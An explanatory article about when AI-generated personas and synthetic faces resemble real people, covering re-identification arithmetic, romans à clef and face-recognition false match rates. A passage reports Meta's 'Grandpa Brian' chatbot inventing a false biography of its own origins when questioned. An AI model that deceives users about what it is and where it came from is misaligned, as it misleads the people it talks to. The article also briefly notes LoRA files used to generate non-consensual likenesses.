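# When an AI-generated character is recognizable as a real person

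## What makes a character recognizable

A persona is a character with a stable set of traits (a face, a voice, a history, a manner) that an AI system portrays or generates. Personas answer customers' questions, keep people company, act in short films and advertise clothes. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes one common kind, a computer-generated persona that posts, gathers followers and endorses brands as a human creator would, although no such person exists. *These 5 'influencers' are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026) profiles five, including Shudu Gram, Emily Pellegrini, Milla Sofia and a grandmother who is friendly with the Biebers.

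Such characters have invented names, and their makers often have no particular person in mind. A real person may still recognize herself in one, or her neighbours may recognize her. Whether the character counts as that person depends on its details, who is looking, and what a given law or ethical rule requires.

### How a persona is generated

Most personas start from a written brief that the model receives before any conversation begins. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers for many kinds of users, includes the text of one. The brief starts with an instruction to role-play a person with a given profile, followed by the profile and a set of rules. The model must "stay fully in character" and must not announce that it is role-playing. It then writes the messages such a person would send to a computer assistant and answers the assistant's questions as that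 person would.

A single sentence can also make a character recognizable. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how role-play shifts models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values, using 100 short personas from an earlier large-scale collection. One is a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora. Another is a Slovenian industrial designer who has known Nika Zupanc since college. Zupanc is a real designer, so readers could take this persona for one of her classmates. Models readily play such personas. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the character that language models adopt by default, found that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B often answered as a human being as soon as it had a role prompt, though it usually acknowledged the role-play when asked directly.

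The character's face comes from an image generator, a model trained on a very large number of captioned pictures. The maker types a description, and the model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture that fits the description remains. Different starting noise produces a different face, so to keep the same face across many pictures, the maker gives the model the chosen picture as a reference. The voice comes from a speech model that turns text into sound. The maker either describes the voice (low, hoarse, unhurried) or supplies a short recording for the model to imitate, in which case the voice is based on a particular speaker from the start.

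The details of a persona can come from users, from the operator (the company that runs the service) or from the model's training data. Users write personas on sites such as Character.ai, which has thousands of AI personalities and, according to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), more than 20 million monthly visitors. The operator may write a name, a backstory and a profile picture. The model fills in the rest. Suppose the brief mentions a retired baker and a user asks where she grew up. Nobody has written an answer, so the model produces one that is probable given the text it learned from. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* describes personas as abstractions that emerge from statistical patterns in that text and often amplify its stereotypes. A stereotype doesn't identify a particular person, but where one famous person accounts for much of what people have written about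 a type, the probable answer may be that person's home town. A persona with a general brief can also become specific in conversation, through details that nobody at the company has read.

Tracing a detail back to its origin is difficult, as the case of the generated actress Tilly Norwood shows. The Dutch comedian and technologist Eline Van der Velden developed Norwood with her production company, Particle6 (Smith, 2025, *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*). The studio refuses to release the dataset behind Norwood, according to Tom's Guide's *I dug into how AI actress Tilly Norwood was trained*. Releasing it might not help much. Dominic Lees, who teaches filmmaking at the University of Reading, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that training data is a "black box" and that even the developer does not know where a model's output comes from.

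Asking a persona who it is based on does not provide evidence of its origins, because the model's in-character answers are part of the role. Morrow (2025), in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*, interviewed "Grandpa Brian", a chatbot Meta ran on Instagram, shortly before the company removed it. According to its replies, the developers had interviewed 100 retirees through a New York nonprofit and combined a real Brian, who had since died, with the wisdom of the 99 others. The replies also said that Brian's daughter had consulted for Meta. Morrow found that the nonprofit, the real Brian and the daughter did not exist. Later replies described the biography as fictional but still as a composite of real African American elders' lives. Meta's spokesperson did not respond when Morrow asked whether any of the story was credible.

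### Archetype, composite, indirect likeness, digital replica

An archetype is a character defined only by traits that many people share. Grandpa Brian's profile, quoted in Engadget's *Meta sends its AI-generated profiles to hell where they belong*, described him as a "retired textile businessman who is always learning", which fits too many men to identify any one of them.

A composite takes its traits from several real people, as when a novelist gives a fictional chef one cook's temper and another's scar. Brian would have been a composite if his story had been true. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA objects that the program behind Norwood learned from the work of countless performers without permission or payment, and Tom's Guide reports the related charge that she is a composite of real actors. That stretches the term, because the chef's scar can be traced to one cook, whereas a face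 produced by a model that has learned from millions of faces may have no feature that can be traced to anyone in particular.

An indirect likeness points to a real person through hints, without using their name, picture or a recording of them. In *The tricky world of faction*, Waldegrave (2007) reviews a novel by Justin Cartwright about an Oxford professor, Elya Mendel, and his German friend, Axel von Gottberg, who is hanged at Plötzensee prison on 26 August 1944 after the failed plot against Hitler. These details point to the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whose father was called Mendel, and his friend Adam von Trott, who was hanged at the same prison on the same day.

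A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated version of a specific person's voice or appearance. In October 2026, an AI-generated selfie of the actress Mia Goth fooled people across the internet. Fear (2026), in *The AI Mia Goth selfie is proof of the internet’s celebrity obsession*, took this as a sign of how attached audiences are to celebrities. A synthetic performer is a generated performer presented as human but not meant to be any identifiable person. Norwood's makers put her in this category, but some of the people who think they resemble her would disagree.

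### Cue, audience and inference

Every test of recognizability, legal or technical, involves a cue, an audience and an inference. A cue is any feature of the character that could lead someone to a real person, such as a job, a scar, a town or a turn of phrase. The audience is the group whose recognition counts under the test, which may be the general public, the person's acquaintances, or anyone with reasonable means of finding out. The inference is the step that takes this audience from the cue to the person. A character is identifiable when a stated audience, using stated means, can link it to one particular person, so a claim that a character is identifiable is incomplete unless it names both the audience and the means.

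The name Mendel in Cartwright's novel points to Berlin only for readers who know something of his family. The date and the prison are enough for anyone willing to look up the executions. Cartwright states in an afterword that the book draws in part on the friendship between the two men, so any reader can make the link without prior knowledge. Waldegrave found it odd to publish a roman à clef with its key.

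The roman à clef, or "novel with a key", is a novel about real people under invented names, and it raised most of these problems long before AI-generated characters existed. *Are you talking about me?* (Walsh, 2003) traces the form to seventeenth-century France, where readers could buy a separate key identifying the real people. In Britain, Delarivier Manley's *The New Atalantis* (1709) attacked leading Whig politicians under made-up names. A two-page pamphlet, *The Key to Atalantis. Part I*, dated 1709 or 1710, identified the members of society she satirized in the first volume. People at court could infer who they were without the key, but readers far from London could use it to identify them too.

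CELM's *Delarivier Manley*, an entry in a catalogue of literary manuscripts, records that the authorities arrested Manley for libel in October 1709. The case was dismissed. She maintained that her characters corresponded to no real people. To prove her wrong, those she had offended would have had to show that the scandalous stories were recognizably about them.

When a novelist doesn't say who the characters are based on, readers guess, and their guesses differ. Several men accused one another of being the model for Ivo Sponge, the hat-wearing literary charlatan in Amanda Craig's *A Vicious Circle*, or claimed to be the model themselves. Walsh was briefly a suspect. Readers had noticed a few giveaway names elsewhere in the book, such as Ben Gorgle, editor of *Grunt*, which resembled Bill Buford of *Granta*, and concluded that every character must be based on a real person. In a later novel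 Craig made Sponge a film critic, and that one detail was enough to shift suspicion to another man. A former friend who had recently married a film critic telephoned to complain.

Recognition thus depends partly on what the audience expects. *The Roman à Clef Reconsidered*, a review of Sean Latham's book *The Art of Scandal*, points out that schools train readers to keep an author's biography out of the interpretation of a novel, and that the roman à clef requires them to do the reverse. Once people suspect that a character is based on a real person, they try to work out who it is, and they start to treat details they would otherwise have taken as colour as clues.

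### The rower

A single invented persona, the rower, can carry the argument from here on. She gives advice in an app. The operator wrote her brief, and nobody there had a real woman in mind. The brief grows in steps, each of which keeps everything before it:

- (a) she is a gruff retired athlete who gives advice;
- (b) she is a former Olympic rower who runs a bakery;
- (c) she lives in Ormsquay, a harbour town of 9,000 people;
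- (d) she ends every interview with the catchphrase "The bread won't row itself."

At step (a) she is an archetype. The candidate set is the real people who fit all the details given so far, and each further step either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. If a real woman fit everything up to step (d), the persona might well be an indirect likeness of her, even without a name, picture or recording. A stranger can look up an Olympic career and a town, but the catchphrase identifies her mainly to people who have heard her say it.

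Six web searches found no real person who, like the character, is a former Olympic rower running a bakery. The closest matches were Rosey Fletcher, an Olympic bronze medallist in snowboarding who took up cake baking (Anchorage Daily News, *An Anchorage Olympian's journey from snowboarder to cake baker*, 2016), and Jo Brigden-Jones, an Australian kayaker whose website described her cake business (*Tokyo Olympics*, 2021). The searches could have missed a rower whose bakery never appeared in a newspaper, so the town is invented too.

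Each legal section applies its test to the rower, assuming that Ormsquay exists and that a woman there fits the description and objects. The main bodies of law are the right of publicity, which gives people control over commercial use of their identity; defamation, which requires that readers understand a statement to be about the claimant; and data protection, which covers information about people who could be identified indirectly.

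### Four questions that people confuse

Disputes about a character tend to mix up whether the maker used a real person as a source, whether the maker meant to refer to that person, whether anyone recognizes the person, and whether anyone is harmed. These questions can have different answers.

At a press conference in Copenhagen in 1947, Evelyn Waugh distinguished drawing on real life from depicting real people. According to the Evelyn Waugh Society's *D J Taylor on the Roman-à-Clef*, he said that he had never been able to write a roman à clef and that his figures were "free fantasy", even though real life had inspired him as much as it had any other novelist. A novelist may say this in good faith or as a precaution, but readers don't have to accept it in either case.

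Readers can also recognize a real person in a character that has no real source and was not intended as a likeness. McGill (2013), in *The Treacherous Imagination*, a study of fiction that draws on private life, describes what happened after he published a novel with invented characters in a small town modelled on Wiarton, the village where he grew up. Locals told him how accurately he had portrayed the new owner of the convenience store, though he had not known there was a new owner. Members of his family argued over whether the blurred photograph on the cover showed his mother or his cousin, but it showed neither. The town was the only real cue, but it was so small that "the owner of the convenience store" could refer to only one person. The Ormsquay of step (c) would have the same effect.

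People can also miss or deny a real resemblance to themselves. A *Short Cuts* column in the London Review of Books suggests that novelists can usually rely on the vanity of their victims, who either fail to recognize themselves in an unflattering portrait or are too embarrassed to admit it. Their colleagues may still have recognized them immediately.

Recognition does not always hurt. A friend of McGill's, a champion whistler, wondered whether a passing mention of whistling was a nod to him, and McGill's father, whose childhood nickname was Tiger, cheerfully declared himself the model for the tiger. Tracey Scoffield, the former partner of the novelist Hanif Kureishi, felt very differently about his *Intimacy*, which she said was not merely a novel: "You may as well call it a fish." McGill explains that such cases injure people both by exposing their private lives through accurate details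 and by giving readers who recognize them a false impression through invented ones. Changing a few facts, the usual way to disguise a source, may therefore make matters worse if readers still recognize the person. So may the details that a model makes up to fill gaps in a brief.

These questions work differently when the character is generated, as Norwood shows. The reporter Jane Bradley writes that the Scottish actor Briony Monroe believes Norwood's makers used an image of her face. IBTimes UK's *This TikTok Musician Could Be AI Actress Tilly Norwood's Real-Life Double* presents a second candidate, the Nashville musician Stella Hennen. Norwood's resemblance to both women is weak evidence that the face derives from either of them. But viewers may take Norwood for Monroe or Hennen, and either woman could lose work as a result, whether or not her image was in the dataset.

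One can at least ask a novelist about sources and intentions, and sometimes get an honest answer. The rower's operator could truthfully say that it did not mean to refer to anyone, but it could not rule out that some baker's interviews were in the training data. An outsider could find out whether people in Ormsquay recognize a neighbour in the rower, and how that affects the neighbour, by going there and asking.

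## How separate details add up to one person

Each line of the rower's brief rules out most of the people who could otherwise be her, and multiplication gives a rough count of those who remain. If N is the population and p1, p2, p3 and so on are the shares of people who have each trait, the expected number of people who fit them all is:

E = N × p1 × p2 × p3 × ...

Each share after the first must be a share of the people who match all the earlier details. For the rower, p2 is the proportion of former Olympic rowers who run a bakery, which may differ considerably from the proportion of the whole population who do. For a face or a voice, the false match rate serves as p.

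### The rower's candidate set

The figures here are assumptions, because nobody keeps statistics on Olympic rowers who run bakeries. Suppose the country has 60 million people, of whom 600 are former Olympic rowers. If one in 500 of those rowers runs a bakery, the expected number of rower-bakers is 1.2. If one in 2,000 of those lives in Ormsquay, the expected number there is 0.0006. The assumed share of 1 in 2,000 is about three times Ormsquay's share of the population (9,000 people, or 1 in 6,667), because former rowers probably settle in harbour towns more often than other people do. Counting only women would roughly halve the results without changing the argument.

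| Detail | Share of those who already fit | People left | Bits added | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former Olympic rower | 1 in 100,000 | 600 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Runs a bakery | 1 in 500 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 25.6 |
| Lives in Ormsquay | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0006 | 11.0 | 36.5 |

The last two columns show the same calculation in bits. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, and a trait shared by a fraction p of people provides −log2 p bits. Singling out one person among the 8.2 billion on Earth takes about 33 bits (log2 of 8.2 billion), and one among 60 million takes 25.8. Adding the bakery brings the rower's total almost exactly to 25.8 bits, and adding the town puts it nearly 11 bits above that.

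When details are combined, their shares of the population are multiplied but their bits are added, so bits make it easy to see which details matter most. In a primer on the subject, the digital-rights group EFF compares two American ZIP codes. Living in 90210 (Beverly Hills), with 21,733 residents in 2007, is worth 18.2 bits, while living in 40203 (part of Louisville), with 452, is worth 23.8. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), a test of whether language models keep to limits on what they may disclose, uses the same measure to explain why an age of 100 narrows the field far more than an age of 21.

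E is an average, so 1.2 does not mean that anyone fits. If people acquire these traits independently of one another, there is a 30% chance that the country has no former Olympic rower with a bakery, a 36% chance that it has exactly one and a 34% chance that it has two or more. With Ormsquay added to the brief, the chance that nobody fits is 99.94%. An invented persona with this much detail is therefore very unlikely to match a real person.

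### Coincidence or source

Suppose a woman in Ormsquay does match. Either the details came from her by some route (the operator, a user, the model's training data) or the match is a coincidence. Somebody was certain to fit if the details came from her, but the chance was only 0.0006 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.0006, meaning the match is about 1,700 times as probable if she is the source as it is if she isn't.

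The odds that she is the source also depend on how often personas are based on real people, so they are not simply 1,700 to 1. Suppose an operator has a million personas as specific as the rower. If 1 in 100 copies a real person, there are 10,000 copies and about 600 coincidental matches, so 94% of the personas that match someone are copies. If only 1 in 10,000 is a copy, there are 100 copies and still about 600 coincidental matches, so the figure drops to 14%. An operator who knows how its briefs came about can estimate the proportion of copies, but the woman in Ormsquay usually can't.

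If she also uses the catchphrase, the ratio rises by an amount that depends on how easily somebody else would think of it. If one rowing baker in 10,000 would come up with "The bread won't row itself", the ratio reaches about 17 million. But a language model writing a catchphrase for a rowing baker has only a few obvious puns to choose from. If one attempt in 50 would produce this one, the ratio is about 83,000. Either figure is strong evidence of a source, but neither shows whether the operator knew of her.

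A different calculation applies if the operator admits that it based the rower on a real person but won't say whom. *Forensic identification* (Slooten and Meester, 2012) analyses the equivalent problem in criminal law, known as the island problem. An unknown member of a population of N + 1 committed a crime and has a trait that each person has with probability p. Someone picked at random turns out to have the trait. The criminal has it, and on average Np of the others do too, so the probability that this person is the criminal is 1 / (1 + Np).

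If a woman chosen at random turned out to be a former Olympic rower, there would be a 1 in 601 chance that she was the source. If she also ran a bakery, the chance would be 45%, and if the bakery were in Ormsquay, it would be 99.9%. Slooten and Meester show that the probability is higher if someone searches until they find a person who fits. A reporter who looked for a rower with a bakery and stopped at the first one would have a 58% chance of having found the source, rather than 45%. A person picked at random is more likely to fit if many people do, so a match suggests that there are many. A match found by searching doesn't suggest this, because the search was bound to find someone.

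### Details that overlap

These results depend on each share being conditional on the details before it. A Los Angeles prosecutor ignored this condition in a 1964 robbery case. After somebody pushed Juanita Brooks over in an alley and took her purse, witnesses described a blonde white woman with a ponytail who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a mustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted the description, but the identifications were weak, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the multiplication rule. The prosecutor then multiplied six figures of his own, including 1 in 4 for a man with a mustache and 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard, and arrived at 1 in 12 million.

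The jury convicted the couple. In *People v. Collins* (Sullivan, 1968), the California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction (Janet had not appealed). The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six probabilities, and he had treated overlapping traits as independent. Most men with beards also have mustaches, so the mustache adds almost nothing once the beard is known. Leaving out the mustache changes the estimate from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 3 million.

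An appendix to the opinion shows that the prosecutor's figure would not have proved his case even if it were correct. If at least one of 12 million couples fits the description, the chance that another also fits is about 41%. The same calculation gives 48% for the rower as described before the brief mentions Ormsquay.

A vivid brief can thus contain much less information than it seems to. In EFF's example, learning that someone is a Capricorn gives 3.58 bits of information on its own, 1.63 bits if you already know the person was born in December, and none if you know the birthday. Likewise, saying that the rower gets up at four in the morning would add little, because the rower is a baker and bakers usually get up early. If Ormsquay had a national rowing centre and one retired rower in 20 lived there, the expected number of matches would be 0.06 instead of 0.0006, and a match would be far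 weaker evidence of a source.

Multiplying each trait's share of the whole population can also overestimate how many people have both traits, when the two seldom go together. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that remove identifying details from text, gives the example that a 30-year-old woman who is a chief executive is easier to single out than a 50-year-old man who is one, though neither her age nor her sex is rare. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) found the ordinary-looking record of a white man born in 1954 in a Chicago postal area that was mainly a retirement community, where fewer than 12 people were under 65. Sweeney concluded that one generally cannot predict rare combinations from the frequency of each trait, and has to count the combinations themselves.

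### How many people are unique

Sweeney did such a count for the United States, using the 1990 census, and found that 87% of the population probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The figure was 53% with town or city in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

Sweeney used a rule of thumb to decide who was "probably unique." For each area and age group, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. People aged 19 to 24 have 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 possible combinations, so if an area had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as probably unique. This overestimates how many are unique, because birthdays aren't spread evenly. If 4,380 people were distributed at random among 4,380 combinations, only about 37% would have a combination that no one else shared.

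Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated how many Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The 2000 census gives the number of people of each sex and year of age in each area. If births fall evenly over the year, a group of n people is expected to contain n × (364/365)^(n−1) who share their birthday with nobody else in the group. The estimate was 63% for 2000 and 61% for 1990. Golle could not explain the gap with Sweeney's 87% but suspected that the coarse age data available for 1990 contributed to it. Sweeney's rule of thumb probably accounts for much of the gap.

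Golle also found that the share of unique people falls from 63% to 4.2% when only the month and year of birth are known, and to 0.2% when only the year is known. By county, sex and full date of birth, 14.8% of people were unique, but 43.6% were in a group of five or fewer. People were hardest to single out on military bases and in college towns. For example, a 19-year-old woman in College Station, Texas, shared her sex, age and ZIP code with 3,744 others.

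Real data usually cover only a sample of people, so a record that is unique in the sample may have a double outside it, and a match could be a coincidence. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) reports an argument among scientists over this point. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) present a model that learns from a sample how common each value is and how the traits depend on one another, then calculates the chance that a given combination is unique in the whole population. Tested on 210 populations, it scored between 0.84 and 0.97 at separating unique people from the rest, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. The researchers estimate that 99.98% of Americans could be correctly re-identified in any dataset using 15 demographic attributes.

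*How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* (2026) warns that an artificial dataset imitating a whole population can show which combinations of details are unique among real people, and that the usual privacy tests don't measure this risk. A persona drawn from such data could have one of those combinations.

These studies start from a real record and test whether it could belong to anyone else. A persona may have no real record behind it, and then a match on sex, birth date and ZIP code is weak evidence that it depicts a real person. Golle found that a typical American under 50 shares their sex, year of birth and ZIP code with about 200 people. If a model invents a woman of that age and gives her a real ZIP code and a full birth date, there is therefore about a 42% chance that at least one real woman matches her on all three. The likelihood ratio for such a match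 is only 2.4. Even if exactly one real woman in the country matches the persona, the match could be a coincidence.

### Composites

Usually no real person fits every detail of a composite character. A fictional chef with one cook's temper and another's scar, for example, fully matches neither cook. But someone who worked with the scarred cook may still think the chef is based on him, even if the chef is calmer or drives a different car.

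Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed a model of how people make such comparisons, the contrast model. It describes each object as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here a is the persona and b is the real person. A ∩ B is the set of features they share, A − B is the set only the persona has, and B − A is the set only the person has. The function f measures how much the features stand out, and θ, α and β set how much each of the three sets counts. Similarity grows with shared features and shrinks with features that only one of them has.

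Rarity is one reason a feature may stand out, so bits can serve as a rough proxy for f. Say that the persona and a real woman are both former Olympic rowers (16.6 bits) but differ in hair colour, marital status, and whether they have children or a dog. If each of these four details is worth about one bit, and θ, α and β are all 1, their similarity is 16.6 − 4 − 4 = 8.6. A second woman matches the persona on all four details but has never rowed, so her score is 4 − 16.6 = −12.6. Because one rare match outweighs four mismatches, changing a source's hair and pets does very little to hide their identity.

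Tversky's own data give some support for weighting features this way. He asked 48 people to rate the similarity of each pair in a set of 12 vehicles, and another 40 to list each vehicle's features. The number of shared features correlated at .68 with the ratings. When he gave more weight to features that many people mentioned, and less to those that many vehicles had, the correlation rose to .84. He made both changes together, so the improvement can't be credited to rarity alone. Rating the similarity of vehicles is also quite different from recognizing a person.

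Mixing hides the sources when none of them contributes anything rare. Suppose five cooks each give the chef one trait that 1 person in 20 has. In a country of 60 million, three million people have any one of these traits, so no cook stands out. If Grandpa Brian had really combined 100 retirees, most of them would have been hidden in the same way, except anyone whose unusual life story was used whole. But several ordinary traits can be rare in combination when they come from the same person. If all five traits came from one cook and were independent, only about 19 people in the country would have them all. A maker who wants to protect the sources therefore has to consider all the traits taken from each person together.

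Even then, the answer depends on whom the audience has in mind. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. Likewise, readers who know several cooks may recognize a different one in the chef depending on which others they think of.

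Fame also affects whom people recognize. People tend to compare less prominent things to more prominent ones. Of 69 students, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. People are likely to see a composite of one famous athlete and four unknown ones as the famous one, even if all five contributed equally.

The model needs a list of features before it can compare anything, and critics have objected to this requirement. *On the similarity of features* argues that people pick out features by judging similarity, so nobody can fix the list in advance or apart from the context. If the operator renamed Ormsquay "Ormsby Harbour", somebody would have to decide whether that was still a shared feature before applying the formula.

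### Unique on paper

A description can fit only one person without anyone recognizing that person in it. In *American Scientist*, Hayes (2014) notes that dozens of people share his name, while the list of web pages he visited in the past week is surely his alone. His friends would recognize him by his name but not from the list.

Identifying a person from a unique combination of details requires a source that links those details to a name. Sweeney used the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which cost twenty dollars and gave each voter's name, address, sex, ZIP code and date of birth. Sweeney later tried the method on volunteers who had published their genetic data without their names. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth, and Sweeney's team named 241 of these, or 42%, according to Schneier (2013) in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*. Golle's work suggests that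 63% would be unique, and the team probably named fewer because public records did not list everyone. Of the names the team gave, 97% were correct if nicknames counted.

People with a public record are easier to find. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes an attempt to identify people from supposedly anonymous search data. The testers targeted people with a lot of public information about them, such as lawyers, whose detailed biographies make it easier to match them to their searches. They thought the risk to others might be lower. A former Olympian is in much the same position as the lawyers. Someone could spend an evening going through the team lists, or have a language model do it, to find an athlete connected with a bakery.

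The neighbours don't need to look anything up, because they are choosing among far fewer people. Someone who knows 500 people needs only nine bits of information to single out one of them, so "a gruff baker who used to row" may be enough in Ormsquay, though it would fit plenty of people elsewhere. The neighbours may also be wrong, because they consider only people they know, and the character's real source, if there is one, may live somewhere else.

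Facts that let a stranger identify someone often don't help acquaintances recognize them. If the persona had the real woman's exact date of birth and postcode, a stranger with a register listing both could find her, but few of her customers would recognize her from those details.

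## Resemblance in generated faces and voices

A reader can split a written brief into details and estimate how rare each one is, but this is harder with faces and voices. People recognize a face as a whole and often can't say which feature made them recognize it, and there is little data on how common particular features are. Recognition software avoids this problem by giving each pair of faces or voices a single similarity score.

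### How software compares faces and voices

A face recognizer is a neural network that turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers usually several hundred entries long. Developers train it on many photographs of each person until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones, though people who look alike still get lists that are close to each other. Speaker recognizers do the same with voice recordings.

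To compare two faces, the software measures the angle between their embeddings, u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. To decide which scores count as a match, testers usually run the recognizer on thousands of pairs of photographs showing different people and pick a threshold that only a small share of those pairs exceed. That share is the false match rate. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, set it at 0.1%, the operational minimum that the EU's border agency, Frontex, recommends. For EdgeFace, one of the recognizers they tested, the threshold was about 0.23, so two photographs can match with a score much closer to 0 than to 1. Lowering the threshold identifies more genuine matches but also produces more false ones.

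A match means only that two strangers would rarely score so high. The strength of this evidence depends on how many strangers the software has compared.

### How many strangers match

At a border gate, the software compares one traveller with one passport, and an error rate of one in 1,000 is tolerable. Asking whether a generated face looks like anybody is a different task, because it compares one face with a great many people. The expected number of coincidental matches is the false match rate multiplied by the number of people:

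| People compared | Number | Matches at 1 in 1,000 | Matches at 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gallery of celebrities | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Ormsquay | 9,000 | 9 | 0.009 |
| The rower's country | 60 million | 60,000 | 60 |
| The world | 8.2 billion | 8.2 million | 8,200 |

Even a recognizer that confuses one pair of strangers in a million would match a generated face with about 8,200 living people. Such a match provides about 20 of the 33 bits of information needed to single out one person on Earth.

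The rates are less reliable than the table suggests because they come from random pairs of strangers, which include men paired with women and children paired with pensioners. If false matches occur only between people of the same sex, the rate within one sex is double the overall rate. A gallery of only actresses would then produce 0.002 coincidental matches for a generated actress instead of 0.001.

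Borsukiewicz and colleagues studied nine sets of synthetic faces, which developers use to train recognizers with less reliance on real people's photographs. For each synthetic face, they found the most similar photograph in each of four collections of real faces and checked whether the score passed the 0.1% threshold. Nearly every synthetic face matched someone in two of the collections, CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M, even when its generator had never had contact with those collections. The researchers call these matches "phantom leakage".

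Chance would produce most of this resemblance. If a face-recognition system wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people, any face should accidentally match about ten of the 10,572 people in the CASIA-WebFace dataset and about 200 of the 205,990 in WebFace4M.

By the same reasoning, the 10,177 people in a third collection, CelebA, should also have produced a match for nearly every synthetic face. With EdgeFace, 97.4% of the faces in a synthetic set called HyperFace matched someone in CelebA, but with another recognizer, IResNet18, only 0.3% did. Both recognizers had the same nominal false match rate, which the researchers had measured on a separate collection of photographs. A rate of "one in a million" therefore describes a recognizer's performance on a particular set of test pictures, and it can be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more on others.

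### A rule based on resemblance alone

If a law let people object to any generated face that a recognizer matched with their own at a false match rate of one in a million, each generated face would have about 8,200 potential objectors worldwide. Hardly any of them would have a connection with it. A photograph of a real model in a clothing catalogue would have just as many, because strangers resemble her too.

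A stricter threshold doesn't fix the rule. For a generated face to match fewer than one person in the world by coincidence, on average, the false match rate would have to be below one in 8.2 billion. A threshold that strict would miss many real likenesses in which the lighting or angle differed, and would still confuse identical twins.

Protecting only celebrities makes the rule workable, because just one generated face in 1,000 would match someone in the gallery by accident. A match would still not reliably identify a copy, because accidental matches can outnumber copies, as they can among written personas. If 100 of a company's million generated faces copied a celebrity, about 1,000 others would match by accident, so only about one flagged face in 11 would be a copy. A match is a good reason to look into how the face was made, but the rule would not protect anyone outside the gallery.

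If the operator gave the rower a face and it matched the one woman in Ormsquay who fits the brief, the chance of coincidence would shrink by a further factor of up to a million. The reduction would be smaller if the operator had generated the face from the brief, because an image of "a weathered former rower in her fifties" is more likely than a random face to resemble her.

### A name, a photograph or a recording

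A generated character is most likely to resemble a real person when its maker supplies images or recordings of that person. A face swap puts someone's face on another body, and inpainting redraws part of an existing picture. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) points out that the output of either technique may contain a real person's likeness because of how it is made, so no similarity score is needed to establish where the likeness came from.

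With a few pictures and a home computer, a maker can also train a small add-on file, known as a LoRA, that adjusts part of an image generator so it reliably produces a chosen subject. Mai and colleagues cite a count of 35,000 such files on public sharing sites that could produce non-consensual images of particular people. Filters that block names are not enough to prevent likenesses, because the wording of a prompt does not reliably predict what a model will draw.

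Disputes over AI voices are often about permission, because there is little doubt about the source. STV News' *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'* also covers the voice-over artist Gayanne Potter, who believes that the company Readspeaker created its AI voice "Iona" from her recordings. The train operator ScotRail uses the voice for announcements. Potter had understood that the recordings were for accessibility. Readspeaker says it has a contract with her and has dealt with her concerns.

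A generator can also receive a real person's face as a reference without anyone choosing that person. Makers of synthetic face sets want many pictures of each invented person, so they give the generator an identity signal, an extra input that keeps the face constant. They often derive this signal from real faces. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of such sets, had noted reports that one set, CemiFace, looked very like its source images. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found an explanation in the set's folders, each of which holds 55 pictures of one invented person. The last five pictures in each folder were copies of a real person's photograph that the generator had received as a signal.

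### Memorized faces

An image generator sometimes reproduces a training picture almost exactly. In the standard early measurement, from 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model would reproduce the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data. It closely copied 109 of them, or about one in 3,200. These were the images it was most likely to memorize, so the rate for an ordinary person's holiday photograph should be far lower. Pictures of famous people are more likely to be reproduced because websites republish the same ones repeatedly.

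Near-copies are only part of the problem, since a model can also learn a face well enough to draw it in poses that no photograph shows. To detect this, Borsukiewicz and colleagues needed a measure that phantom matches would not distort. They reasoned that strangers resemble one another to some extent anyway, and that a synthetic face is suspicious only if it is closer to a real person than real strangers are to each other. Their measure, Scaled Overlap, is

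SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx

Here f_S is the distribution of similarity between each synthetic face and its nearest real face, and F_R(x) is the share of real faces whose similarity to their nearest stranger is x or less. SO is the percentage chance that a random synthetic face has a closer real neighbour than a random real face does. A score of 50 means synthetic faces are no closer to real people than strangers are to each other. To test the measure, the researchers mixed known proportions of real photographs into one of the synthetic sets, and SO rose linearly with that proportion.

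The researchers then compared all nine sets with all four collections, averaging each invented person's pictures into one embedding. Only three of the 36 comparisons scored above 50. CemiFace scored 93.3 against WebFace4M, while SFace2 scored 68.5 and IDNet 57.1 against CASIA-WebFace. In all three cases, the real collection had been used to train the generator or shape its identity signal. When the researchers removed the five copied photographs from each CemiFace folder, the score fell only to 89, so the generated pictures also resembled the real people.

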